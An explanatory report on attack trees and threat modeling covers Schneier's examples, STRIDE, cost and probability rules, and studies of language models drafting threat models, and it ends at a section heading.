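# Attack trees and threat modeling: finding and judging concrete routes of attack, and what this teaches about AI risk scenarios

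## What attack trees and threat models are

Threat modeling is the practice of working out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it, preferably before anyone tries. The result is a threat model, a written account of what the system is, who might attack it and how, and what its defenders do about those attacks. An attack tree is one way to record how an attack could happen. It is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, broken down into smaller steps. Engineers draw attack trees mostly for computer systems, but published trees also cover financial fraud and elections. The usual first example is a steel safe.

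### Schneier's safe

The example comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, an article for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. A burglar wants to open a safe. Written as an outline, the tree looks like this:

- **Open the safe** (any one of the following)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (any one of the following)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (any one of the following)
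      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (both of the following)
        - Listen in on the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later

The goal at the top is the root. The nine entries with nothing beneath them are leaves, steps that the analyst does not break down further. Every other entry is either an OR node, which the attacker reaches by succeeding at any one of the entries directly below it, or an AND node, which requires all of them. Eavesdropping is the only AND node here, because the owner must say the number and the burglar must be able to hear it.

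A route, called a minimal attack in the technical literature, is a set of leaves that together reach the root but would fail to if any one were removed. The nine leaves of the safe tree make eight routes, seven with one step and one with two. Bribing the owner and also cutting the door is not a ninth route, because either would be enough alone.

Suppose the analyst has studied the safe and marks each leaf "possible" or "impossible", then works up the tree. An OR node is possible if at least one entry directly below it is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In Schneier's example, the possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Because the owner takes bribes, "get it from the owner" is possible, even though threats, blackmail and eavesdropping all fail. That makes "learn the combination" possible, even though nobody has written the number down,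 and so the root is possible too. Eavesdropping fails because it is an AND node with one impossible step. The burglar can listen to the owner's conversations but can't get the owner to say the combination aloud.

A defender has to block every route that reaches an OR node. Even if the owner is honest, a burglar may still be able to cut through the door. A route that runs through an AND node is easier to close, because the defender only has to block one of its steps.

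Whether a step is marked possible or impossible depends on the burglar as well as the safe. In Schneier's patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, "possible" means possible for an attacker whose resources, time and ability the analyst knows. Marks made for a teenager with a crowbar don't show what a professional gang could do. Other yes-or-no marks, such as whether a step is legal or needs special equipment, pass up the tree in the same way. Costs and probabilities also pass up the tree, by rules set out in the section "Working out the cheapest or likeliest route".

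Some published trees are harder to read. In *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his textbook on threat modeling, Shostack (2014) prints an outline with "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" under "attack voting equipment", and asks the reader what the attacker needs. The intended answer is both, in that order. A reader who took the top entry for an OR node would conclude that gathering knowledge alone counts as an attack. Shostack found no consistency between trees in how they show AND, OR or sequence. Some methods have a special symbol for sequence. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than thirty related kinds of diagram, lists a "sequential AND". Its steps must happen in a fixed order, while Schneier's plain AND leaves the order open.

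### Where the method came from

The attack tree developed from the fault tree, which safety engineers use to break an accident down into the failures that could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, traces such methods to American aerospace and missile programs of the early 1960s. The analyst picks one undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backward to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. The causes may be broken hardware, human errors or software faults.

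Early in the Apollo project, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and getting them back. The result was so low that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry had already adopted it by then, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

It is less clear who first applied the diagram to burglary and hacking. In the chapter *Attack Trees* of his book *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier says that he invented it. A survey by Kordy and colleagues starts earlier, with the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991. Weiss drew one for gaining administrator privileges on a Unix computer, and its leaves included planting a Trojan horse and looking over the administrator's shoulder. Amoroso followed in 1994 with "threat trees". According to the same survey, the name "attack trees" first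 appeared in a 1998 paper by Schneier and three others.

That paper, Salter, Saydjari and colleagues' *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (1998), made the attacker an explicit part of the analysis. It describes possible adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and compares these with the system's vulnerabilities to see whether a threat exists. Defenders need to consider countermeasures only for attacks that fit some adversary's means and aims. *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by Amenaza, which sells attack-tree software, attributes the paper to a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency and identifies two of the four authors as NSA employees. Amenaza infers that the intelligence agencies had the method for some time before it was published. That is plausible, but the inference rests largely on how slowly classified work usually comes out.

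The US patent office granted Schneier's patent in December 1998. The article with the safe example came out a year later and gave attack trees their usual form. Many writers still credit Schneier alone for the idea.

Between the two, Microsoft arrived at a different tool. On April 1, 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, told the company's product teams to check every design against six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE:

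- spoofing, or passing oneself off as another user;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation, where users can deny what they did because nobody can trace it;
- information disclosure;
- denial of service, which makes the system unavailable;
- elevation of privilege, where a user gains rights that he or she should not have.

STRIDE is a checklist that starts from a product's design and prompts for things that could happen to it, whereas an attack tree starts from what an attacker wants. The STRIDE paper appeared in an internal Microsoft journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Later methods at Microsoft built on it. *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes one that applies STRIDE to each element in a diagram of the system's data flows.

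### Accidents and attackers

A fault tree describes failures that happen by chance, while an attack tree describes a person who chooses what to do. This is the most important difference when judging what a tree means, though the two can look identical on paper. Schneier's patent treats them as one thing, with accidents and failures as the work of an unintelligent attacker and safety as security "with entropy as the attacker". This is correct about the diagram, but it leaves out the difference between chance and choice.

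Suppose a fuel line has two valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow on its own. Fuel leaks through only if both stick open, so the leak is an AND node. If each valve sticks open on one day in a thousand, independently of the other, both will stick on the same day about once in a million days. A saboteur with access to the valves can jam both in one afternoon, so that probability has no bearing on whether he succeeds. Safety engineers know that two valves may also fail together from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of seals, and Stamatelatos and colleagues discuss at length how to include this in the tree. But such a failure is still an accident, whereas a saboteur jams both valves because he knows that one would not be enough.

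The same handbook warns that accidents which grow out of several common, nearly harmless events are often worse for safety than the single rare disaster that people worry about. Kohnfelder and Garg observed something similar in software, where one minor break-in leads to another until the damage is serious. The handbook's accidents happen only if the small events coincide, whereas an intruder combines them deliberately and keeps trying until the combination works.

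One tree can also contain both kinds of cause. Schneier's patent mentions a bank that thieves can rob only during an accidental fire. An analyst who treats the fire as an accident will look up how often banks burn, but one who is thinking about thieves will also ask what it costs to start a fire. The section "Allowing for an attacker who chooses the route" covers how this affects the numbers.

### Why engineers want concrete routes

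Schneier's article opens by criticizing vendors who advertise "hacker proof software". He argues that the word "security" has no meaning without answers to two questions, "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" Bored graduate students who study a system will usually stop short of bribery and blackmail. Organized criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, and terrorists may be willing to die. The same safe can be adequate against the students and useless against the criminals. Attacks also get easier with time, so the marks on an attack tree's leaves have to be updated.

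Writing out a route of attack gives people specific claims to dispute. It is easier to investigate whether the owner of a safe would take a bribe than whether the safe is secure. The leaves also show what the defender has been taking for granted. Schneier gives the example of an encryption program whose security might depend on nobody being able to bribe its programmers, an assumption that the program's specification would not normally mention.

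That program is PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which encrypts e-mail. The root of the article's second and more instructive tree is reading a PGP-encrypted message. One branch is breaking the encryption algorithms, RSA and IDEA. People had this branch in mind when they argued over whether an RSA key should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The other branches bypass the encryption. An attacker can capture the screen while the recipient reads the decrypted message, using a spy program, a hidden camera or a receiver that picks up the equipment's stray emissions. A keyboard sniffer can record the passphrase, and malicious software can take the private key once the recipient has typed the passphrase. The attacker can also guess the passphrase, since people choose ones far more predictable than the 128-bit keys PGP generates. Schneier compared using a longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground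 and hoping the enemy runs into it. He concluded that the choice of algorithm and the length of the key were probably the least important factors in PGP's overall security.

The article has no measurements to support this, and several of its tools are now obsolete. The argument doesn't need measurements because it depends only on which attacks are easier than others. A longer key makes the hardest branch harder, but an attacker with a choice will take a branch that is easier than breaking the mathematics, if there is one. Noticing this takes a drawing of the whole tree, or something like it, because someone who examines only the cipher will see that it is good and miss the easier branches.

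Trees also save work, because one can serve as a branch of another. Schneier put both the PGP tree and the safe tree into a larger one, whose goal is to read a message sent between two Windows 98 computers. Whoever draws the larger tree needs to know what it would take to reach the root of each smaller tree, but doesn't have to understand locks or ciphers.

### The four questions

A list of routes is one part of a threat model. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, arranges the whole job under four questions, which by his account organize most modern work in the field:

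1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The first question calls for a description of the system, often a diagram of how data moves through it. Attack trees and STRIDE are both ways of answering the second. The third covers countermeasures, and the fourth covers whether the other three answers are any good. In the version in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, the fourth question uses the phrase "a good enough job", which allows for the fact that threat modeling is never finished.

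Most of the rest of this report concerns the second and fourth questions, which are how to find the routes and judge what each would take, and how to tell whether the result can be trusted. These questions are hard even for a house. Schneier describes art thieves in California who used a chainsaw to cut through the walls of homes whose owners had put alarms on the doors and windows. The section "Checking for what the tree leaves out" covers the problem of routes that nobody listed. Later sections apply the same two questions to AI-assisted cyberattacks, and then to step-by-step scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

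## Listing the routes an attacker could take

Before listing ways to attack a system, an analyst has to know what the system consists of. Most analysts record this in a data-flow diagram, which shows where data enters the system, which programs handle it and where it ends up. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, describe the version that Microsoft used. It has four kinds of element:

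- processes, which are running programs;
- data stores, such as files and databases;
- data flows, the one-way arrows that connect the other elements;
- external entities, which are the people and outside systems that supply or receive the data.

The analyst then draws dotted lines, called trust boundaries, between the parts of the system that can rely on each other and everything they shouldn't rely on.

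### The system, the attackers and the goal

Suppose a company uses a program to back up its files every night. The program reads the files from a file server, encrypts them and sends the copies to a storage provider. It created its own encryption key and keeps it in a key store. An administrator runs the program and logs in with a password.

Someone drawing this diagram from the description will probably draw arrows in only one direction, from the file server to the storage provider. Hernan and colleagues show a similar mistake in their example, a sales database for a fictional company. Their first diagram has data going into the database but nobody reading it. The customer never mentioned readers, so a designer might call them out of scope, but for security they are part of the system. Hernan and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, being suspicious of data that comes from nowhere or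 goes nowhere. A backup is only useful if the company can get its files back, so the backup diagram also needs arrows from the storage provider to the program and from the program to the file server.

The finished diagram has twelve elements. The backup program is the only process. The two data stores are the key store and the copies at the storage provider, and the two external entities are the administrator and the file server. The seven data flows connecting them are the files going in, the encrypted copies going out and coming back, the restored files, the key entering and leaving the key store, and the administrator's commands.

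The trust boundary runs around the backup program and the key store, leaving even the company's own file server outside. Hernan and colleagues do the same with the salespeople's computers in their example, because an attacker can send data to the company's server without using the company's software. A program that accepts files from "the file server" will accept them from any machine that claims to be the file server.

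The analyst also has to decide who might attack and what each attacker can do. An employee of the storage provider can copy or delete the encrypted copies but doesn't have the key. A criminal gang has money and time but starts with no access. The administrator can already do nearly everything the program can. Hernan and colleagues warn against relaxing just because nobody can imagine why anyone would want the data, so the analyst should assume that someone does.

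One attacker can have several goals. The gang could read the files and threaten to publish them, or it could destroy the backup and lock the originals so the company has to pay to get them back. These goals need separate trees, because a step that helps with one, such as deleting every backup copy, may be useless for the other.

### Checking every part of the diagram with STRIDE

STRIDE can be used before anyone has settled on a goal. The analyst goes through the diagram and checks each element against the kinds of threat that apply to it. According to Hernan and colleagues, a process can suffer all six. Data stores and data flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. For the backup, this makes 37 checks, compared with 72 if the analyst tried all six threats on all twelve elements. They would turn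 up threats like these:

| Part of the diagram | Kinds of threat to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, file server | Spoofing, repudiation | The administrator deletes old copies and later denies it |
| Backup program | All six | An intruder alters the program so that it stops encrypting |
| Key store, stored copies | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone deletes the key, and nobody can read the copies any more |
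| The seven data flows | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone blocks the connection to the storage provider, and the nightly backup fails |

The main advantage of this method is that the list depends less on what the analyst happens to worry about. An analyst thinking about stolen files may never wonder what happens if the key disappears, but will come across the question when checking the key store for denial of service. The work is also easy to divide. Hernan and colleagues suggest giving the network team the threats to data on the network.

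The disadvantage of STRIDE is that it examines each part of the system separately. In the backup, "someone reads the stored copies" and "someone reads the key store" are separate entries. A thief needs both a copy and the key to read the company's files, so an analyst who rates the entries one at a time could call both minor, even though together they expose every file. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that securing each component doesn't prove the whole system secure, and add that threats often appear only when someone joins systems together. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, reports the same limitation from a trial of STRIDE on a test model of power-grid measuring equipment.

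A variant called STRIDE-per-interaction partly fixes this by examining each data flow together with the elements at its two ends. For example, when checking the flow in which the backup program fetches a copy from the storage provider, an analyst might ask whether the program would notice if someone at the provider had altered the copy. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) presents both the per-element and the per-interaction variants as ways of saving time. There is little evidence that either is better. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which the per-interaction teams did better, but without a significant difference in precision or productivity.

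### Building a tree down from the goal

Shostack gives six steps for building an attack tree:

1. Decide on a representation, including how to show AND and OR.
2. Create the root node. It can be a component or a problem, but Shostack recommends an attacker's goal or an action with a high impact.
3. Create the nodes below it, by brainstorming or from a ready-made division.
4. Consider completeness, by asking at each node whether there is another way it could happen.
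5. Prune the tree, by marking the steps that something already prevents and those that duplicate others.
6. Check the presentation. A tree should fit on a page, and its labels should be short and active, such as "modify file" instead of "attack via modifying file".

For the goal of reading the company's files, the result might look like this:

- **Read the backed-up files** (any one of the following)
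  - Decrypt a stored copy (both of the following)
    - Get a copy (any one of the following)
      - Bribe an employee of the storage provider
      - Break into the company's storage account
    - Get past the encryption (any one of the following)
      - Break the cipher (impossible)
      - Copy the key from the key store
      - Steal the emergency copy of the key from the office safe
  - Make the backup program restore the files for the attacker (any one of the following)
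    - Log in with the administrator's stolen password
    - Bribe the administrator
  - Read the originals on the file server

This makes nine routes. Six combine a way of getting a copy with a way of getting past the encryption, and the other three have a single step. Marking "break the cipher" as impossible rules out two routes and leaves seven. Shostack advises marking such steps instead of deleting them, so readers can see that someone considered them. A tester can also check later whether the step really is impossible.

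Shostack recommends OR trees and expects most trees to be of that kind. The backup tree still needs one AND node, because without it the tree would show that an attacker could read the files just by stealing a copy.

The branches follow one of the divisions that Shostack suggests for the top of a tree, into physical access, subverting software and subverting a person. Physical access leads to the office safe, software to the key store and the storage account, and people to the bribes. Shostack also suggests dividing attacks into those on people, process and technology, or by the stage of a product's life: design, production, distribution, use and disposal. Considering disposal would have led to a step missing from this tree, recovering the key from a disk that the company has thrown away. An analyst who has finished a tree using one division can therefore find missing steps by going through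 another.

STRIDE would probably have missed the office safe and the bribes, because the diagram shows programs and data, and few people would think to draw a sheet of paper in a safe as a data store. But the tree has no entry for deleting the key, because that doesn't help anyone read the files. Shostack suggests using STRIDE to check a tree, and from that check the company would at least see that it needs a second tree for the destruction of its backup. A tree can also be used after STRIDE has produced a list of threats, to show which of them an attacker would have to combine.

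One branch bypasses the backup, since the originals are still on the file server. The people responsible for the backup may not be able to fix this, and Shostack warns that trees produce many entries that their creators can't fix. The branch should still stay in the tree because, as with PGP, stronger encryption doesn't stop an attacker who goes around it.

Limited experimental evidence suggests that attack trees help people find threats. Mbaka and Tuma describe two comparisons of attack trees with misuse cases, which are descriptions of how someone could abuse a system function. People who used attack trees did better in both, although in one the difference in the number of threats found was not statistically significant.

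### Working from a library of past attacks

An analyst can also start from what attackers have already done. MITRE, an American research non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of tactics and techniques that real intruders have used. A tactic is the intruder's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as sending an employee to a fake login page. The analyst considers whether each technique in the catalog would work against the system in the diagram.

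This can be a lot of reading, but picking the attackers first can shorten it. *ISADM* (2025), a method applied to financial systems, starts by identifying real groups that attack the financial sector. The analyst then matches those groups' techniques with threats already found using STRIDE, and uses the matches to work out possible paths of attack.

Someone has already carried out each attack in a library, so nobody has to argue about whether it is far-fetched. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) notes a practical benefit too. Once an analyst has matched a leaf of an attack tree to a technique in ATT&CK, they can use the catalog's existing advice on detecting and stopping it. But a catalog of observed attacks can only contain attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and its entries are general. An analyst who writes "the intruder uses a stolen password" still has to find out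 which password would open the backup program and where the administrator keeps it.

Other fields have their own libraries. Shostack reprints the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' tree of financial fraud, which draws on experience of finding and exposing real frauds. Its payroll branch includes falsified wages and salaries paid to "ghost employees", who don't exist. An auditor can go through the tree node by node and check whether the company would notice each scheme. Some models of AI-assisted cyberattacks use ATT&CK for a similar purpose, as the section "Modeling and testing AI-assisted cyberattacks" explains.

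### The election trees

The largest public set of threat trees, according to Shostack, concerns American elections. A team centered at the University of South Alabama built it for the US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports the running of elections. It has six trees at the top level:

- attack voting equipment;
- perform an insider attack;
- subvert the voting process;
- experience technical failure;
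- attack audit;
- disrupt operations.

The team collected a very large number of threats from a literature review, brainstorming and its own research, then broke them into high-level sets, which individual members organized into trees. The team had also tried to sort the sets into a tree as a group, with a facilitator, but this did not work. Shostack concludes that organizing a tree may take a single person or a very close-knit team, and advises caution about building trees by consensus.

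That is a lot to conclude from one team's experience, and Shostack doesn't explain why the group failed. One possible reason is that the categories in the list overlap. An insider who tampers with a voting machine is both attacking voting equipment and performing an insider attack, and the outline that Shostack models on these trees has "gain insider access" under "attack voting equipment". Technical failure doesn't need an attacker, so that tree is closer to a fault tree. This doesn't make the trees wrong, because listing a threat twice does much less harm than leaving it out. But many threats have no single correct place, so a group can argue indefinitely about where each one belongs.

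A sensible way to divide the work would be to have many people contribute threats and one person arrange them. The others can then check the result for anything missing.

### How concrete an entry must be

A long list of threats is not much use if nobody can tell which of them are real. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) asked two teams of industry practitioners to analyze the same system, which lets a driver or technician update the software in a vehicle's control units from a mobile phone. A team of three applied STRIDE to each element of its diagram of the system. A team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first mark the most valuable assets on the diagram and then look only for threats to those assets. Each team had three hours for training, three to draw its diagram and three to analyze it, though the teams could start the analysis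 early.

The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The first author rated all 13 of the eSTRIDE team's threats correct, but only 12 of the STRIDE team's, and experts from the company checked these ratings. The other 15 lacked enough information to judge. They were in the right place on the diagram and fitted the team's assumptions, but the team had described neither a realistic attack nor a weakness that would allow one.

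One of these entries concerned the theft of data from the phone. The STRIDE team wrote that the phone could lose the credentials, and added, "The phone can be hacked." The recordings show that the team agreed on this without discussing how it could happen. For the same threat, the eSTRIDE team named the data an attacker would collect and what it would give access to. That team had also discussed a feasible way to collect the data.

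Precision is usually measured as the number of correct threats divided by the total of correct and incorrect ones. Both teams had perfect precision by this measure, but the 15 unclear entries counted as neither correct nor incorrect. If they had counted as incorrect, the team that listed them would have had a precision of 12 out of 27, or 44 percent. Someone who reads only the summary figures of a threat-modeling study can easily miss how unclear entries were counted.

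The study is too small to show that eSTRIDE is the better method. It had seven people, one system and one team for each method, so the difference may be due to who was on which team. The researchers, some of whom had invented eSTRIDE, helped choose the teams. The eSTRIDE team also had an extra member, a trainee. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, and the teams found correct threats at similar rates, 3 per hour for STRIDE and 2.6 for eSTRIDE.

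The researchers could check how the eSTRIDE team had handled the STRIDE team's 15 unclear entries. The eSTRIDE team had discussed eight of them, thought of a possible attack for each and decided that it wasn't feasible. It had skipped six under its method's rules for narrowing the search. The last was a high-priority threat, which the eSTRIDE team had described properly. A reader of the STRIDE team's report couldn't have told that one from the other 14. A description of the attack makes it possible to confirm or dismiss a threat.

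An entry is concrete enough when someone could check it and find that it is false. "Someone could steal the backups" is too vague, because nobody would know where to start checking it. A concrete entry would be "An employee of the storage provider who can open customers' files copies the encrypted backups and sells them to a gang that already has the key." The company can ask the provider which employees have that access and whether the provider would notice the copying. It can also consider how the gang would have got the key.

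Leo and colleagues' software writes every threat in a fixed pattern that gives the actor, the access or knowledge the actor starts with, the action, its impact and the consequence. The pattern also helps people notice vague entries, because these leave a slot empty. For example, "The phone can be hacked" has no actor and no starting access. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti also want a description to identify the design flaw, propose a remedy, argue why the threat matters, and fit the system at hand.

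A step in an attack tree can be a leaf, and needs no further breakdown, when someone can test it or reasonably estimate its cost. "Get the key" is too broad, because stealing it from a safe and copying it from a key store take different skills and amounts of money. Breaking a bribe down into the conversation, the payment and the handover would only make the tree longer, unless one of those steps is much harder than the others.

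### Language models as threat modelers

All of this takes time and expertise, and researchers have been testing whether large language models can do some of it. The results vary widely depending on what the researchers measured the models against.

The best results come from a test with known answers. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two programs built with deliberate security holes for people to practice on. They gave diagrams and descriptions of both programs to their own tool, which uses the language model GPT-5, and the same representation of each to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules based on STRIDE. An expert then checked which of the 70 known holes each tool's list of threats covered. The language-model tool covered 65 and Microsoft's tool covered 39.

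Part of this difference comes from how the comparison was set up. Ten of the holes are in the AI customer-support assistant of one program, a mock bank, and Microsoft's tool missed all ten. Without these the score is 55 to 39 out of 60, which is still a clear lead. The 65 also combines the results of two prompts for the bank, and the better prompt alone would have given 61. A bigger problem is that the scores don't account for false alarms. A tool can cover most holes by listing enough threats, but its user then has to sort through the false ones. Both programs are also public, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data. They were renamed to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognize the design.

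Models do worse when their threats are compared with those of human experts. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with four sets of threats representing the work of novices and experts, for two applications that identify people by their biometric data. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but performance was low, and lowest on the expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a test of three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models' output was less detailed and less reliable than the experts' work, but it included some plausible threats that weren't among the 745. When a model lists a threat that the experts didn't, comparing the two lists can't show whether the model invented it or the experts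 missed it.

A language model's score also depends on what counts as a match. In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) had pairs of security engineers write threat models for 100 cloud systems, then measured how much of them language models could reproduce. The best result was 98.7 percent for threats classified by STRIDE and 49.9 percent for ATT&CK. STRIDE has six categories and ATT&CK has far more techniques, so a model must be much more specific to match an ATT&CK entry. Current models may well do better than those tested, which were from early 2025.

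Even sorting threats into the six categories can be hard for a language model. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G mobile networks. Some had extra training in telecommunications or security. Larger models generally did better, but the researchers considered the gains too small and inconsistent for reliable threat modeling.

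Unlike most of these tools, ThreatForest, by Leo and colleagues, drafts whole attack trees. It reads a program's source code, lists threats, builds a tree for each and matches the steps to ATT&CK or a similar catalog. For seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models, with some review by human experts, rated the threats, trees and countermeasures between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The panel found only 29 percent of the matches to catalog techniques defensible. Leo and colleagues attribute this to the component that compares the wording of a step with the wording of the catalog, since a single request to the same language model raised the figure to 63 percent. That single request also matched or beat the whole system on the quality of individual items, though the system had broader coverage. All these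 ratings are based on reading the output, and nobody tried the attack steps.

Since a tool can now write hundreds of steps in one run, a person's job shifts toward checking them. Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment to test how well people do this. Participants have to sort real threats from bogus ones in a list that contains equal numbers of each. They get a data-flow diagram, advice from a language model, both, or neither. Mbaka and Tuma expected that people who trusted the model's first answer would accept more bogus threats. They ran a pilot with 41 master's students to improve the design, and the main experiment was to use practitioners. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

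## Working out the cheapest or likeliest route

Once every leaf of an attack tree has a cost, an analyst can work upward to find the cost of the root, which is the cost of the cheapest route. Under Schneier's rules, an OR node costs as much as the cheapest node directly below it, because the attacker needs only one of them. An AND node costs the sum of the nodes directly below it, because the attacker needs all of them.

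### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A company keeps an encrypted backup, simpler than the one in the previous section, and an attacker wants to read it.

- **Read the backup** (any one of the following): **$5,000**
  - Guess the passphrase: $50,000
  - Bribe the administrator: $20,000
  - Use an unlocked laptop (both of the following): $5,000
    - Enter the office: $2,000
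    - Take an unlocked laptop: $3,000
  - Log in as the administrator (both of the following): $9,000
    - Trick the administrator out of a login: $1,000
    - Pass the second login check: $8,000

The two AND nodes cost $5,000 and $9,000. The root is an OR node, so its cost is the smallest of $50,000, $20,000, $5,000 and $9,000, which is $5,000. That result would be the same whether the passphrase cost $30,000 or $5 million to guess, so the analyst's time is better spent checking the figures for the office and the laptop.

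If the company fits better locks that raise the cost of entering the office from $2,000 to $15,000, the laptop route then costs $18,000. But the cost at the root rises only from $5,000 to $9,000, because the attacker switches to tricking the administrator. Cheaper locks that raised the cost of entry to $6,000 would have increased the cost of the whole attack by the same amount.

Schneier's safe has the same property. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the owner, who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner were paid enough that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest such attack would still cost only $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats.

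This also means that a company can't judge its countermeasures one at a time. Suppose it could also strengthen the second login check, so that passing it costs $30,000 instead of $8,000:

| Countermeasures | Laptop route | Login route | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Better locks | $18,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Stronger login check | $5,000 | $31,000 | $5,000 |
| Both | $18,000 | $31,000 | $18,000 |

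The stronger login check achieves nothing on its own, but together with the locks it doubles the cost of an attack from $9,000 to $18,000. Someone who tested each measure separately would reject the login check and then get little from the locks. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) gives algorithms for this kind of problem. They calculate which combinations of defense spending and attack cost are worth considering, so the defender can see how much security each budget buys.

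### Probability, time and skill

When the tree uses probabilities, each leaf gives the chance that the step works if the attacker tries it, not the chance that anybody tries. The probability at an AND node is the product of the probabilities below it if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Two independent steps that each work half the time will both work a quarter of the time. But if both depend only on whether the same guard is asleep, and he sleeps every other night, they will both work half the time.

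The rule for an OR node depends on how many routes the attacker tries. Suppose three routes have success probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. An attacker who can try only one will choose the best, so the node takes the largest value, 0.3. An attacker who tries all three succeeds unless all three fail. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, which leaves a 0.496 chance of success. The general formula for independent routes is 1 − ∏(1 − p), where p is each route's probability of success and ∏ means the terms are multiplied together.

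An analyst who reports 0.496 should also report the cost of all three attempts, not just the cheapest. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert the defender. An alerted defender would make the next attempt less likely to succeed.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list rules for several quantities, including these:

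| Quantity at the root | OR node takes | AND node takes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Smallest value | Sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | Smallest value | Sum |
| Shortest time, all steps at once | Smallest value | Largest value |
| Lowest skill that is enough | Smallest value | Largest value |
| Probability of the likeliest route | Largest value | Product |

The skill needed at an AND node is the largest value among its steps, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the easier ones too. Time has two rows because a gang can send one member to the office while another telephones the administrator, but a single burglar has to do these steps one after the other.

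In all five pairs of rules, the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, which makes it safe to carry a single number up the tree. For example, if an attacker must spend $2,000 to enter an office and can then take either of two laptops, the lowest total is the same whether the analyst adds the $2,000 before or after picking the cheaper laptop. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues credit Mauw and Oostdijk with showing that the upward calculation is correct for any quantity whose rules have this property, as long as no two branches share a step.

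### When two branches share a step

Suppose a thief has to get through a gate and then into a server room, and the same forged badge opens both. Forging the badge costs $4,000, getting through the gate costs another $1,000, and getting into the server room another $2,000. The thief forges only one badge, so the whole attack costs $7,000. Adding costs up the attack tree gives $11,000, because it counts the badge twice, once in the $5,000 for the gate and again in the $6,000 for the server room.

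This mistake makes the system look safer than it is. The same happens with probabilities at an AND node. If two steps both need the forged badge, which fools the badge readers half the time, and everything else always works, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives 0.25. The true figure is 0.5, because the badge works for both steps or for neither. At an OR node where the attacker tries every route, the mistake makes the system look less safe than it is. Two routes that both need the badge seem to give a 0.75 chance of success, but the chance is still 0.5 because both routes fail if the badge does.

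The analyst first has to decide whether the attacker really does the step only once. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, give an example in which an intruder has to pass a turnstile and then enter an office:

- **Get into the office** (both of the following)
  - Pass the turnstile (any one of the following)
    - Distract the guard: $30
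    - Forge a badge: $100
  - Enter the door (any one of the following)
    - Forge a badge: $100
    - Follow an employee in: $80

Adding the costs up the tree gives $30 + $80 = $110. If one badge works for both, the intruder can do it for $100. Both answers appear in the literature as the "minimum cost" of such a tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras*, notes that the upward calculation assumes the attacker repeats a shared step for each node that needs it. This assumption would be right if the badge worked only once.

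Someone drawing the tree can show the difference by using one leaf for a reusable badge and two leaves for two separate badges. This only helps if the software treats the two cases differently, which is easy to test by entering this example and checking whether the answer is $100 or $110.

### Minimal attacks and decision diagrams

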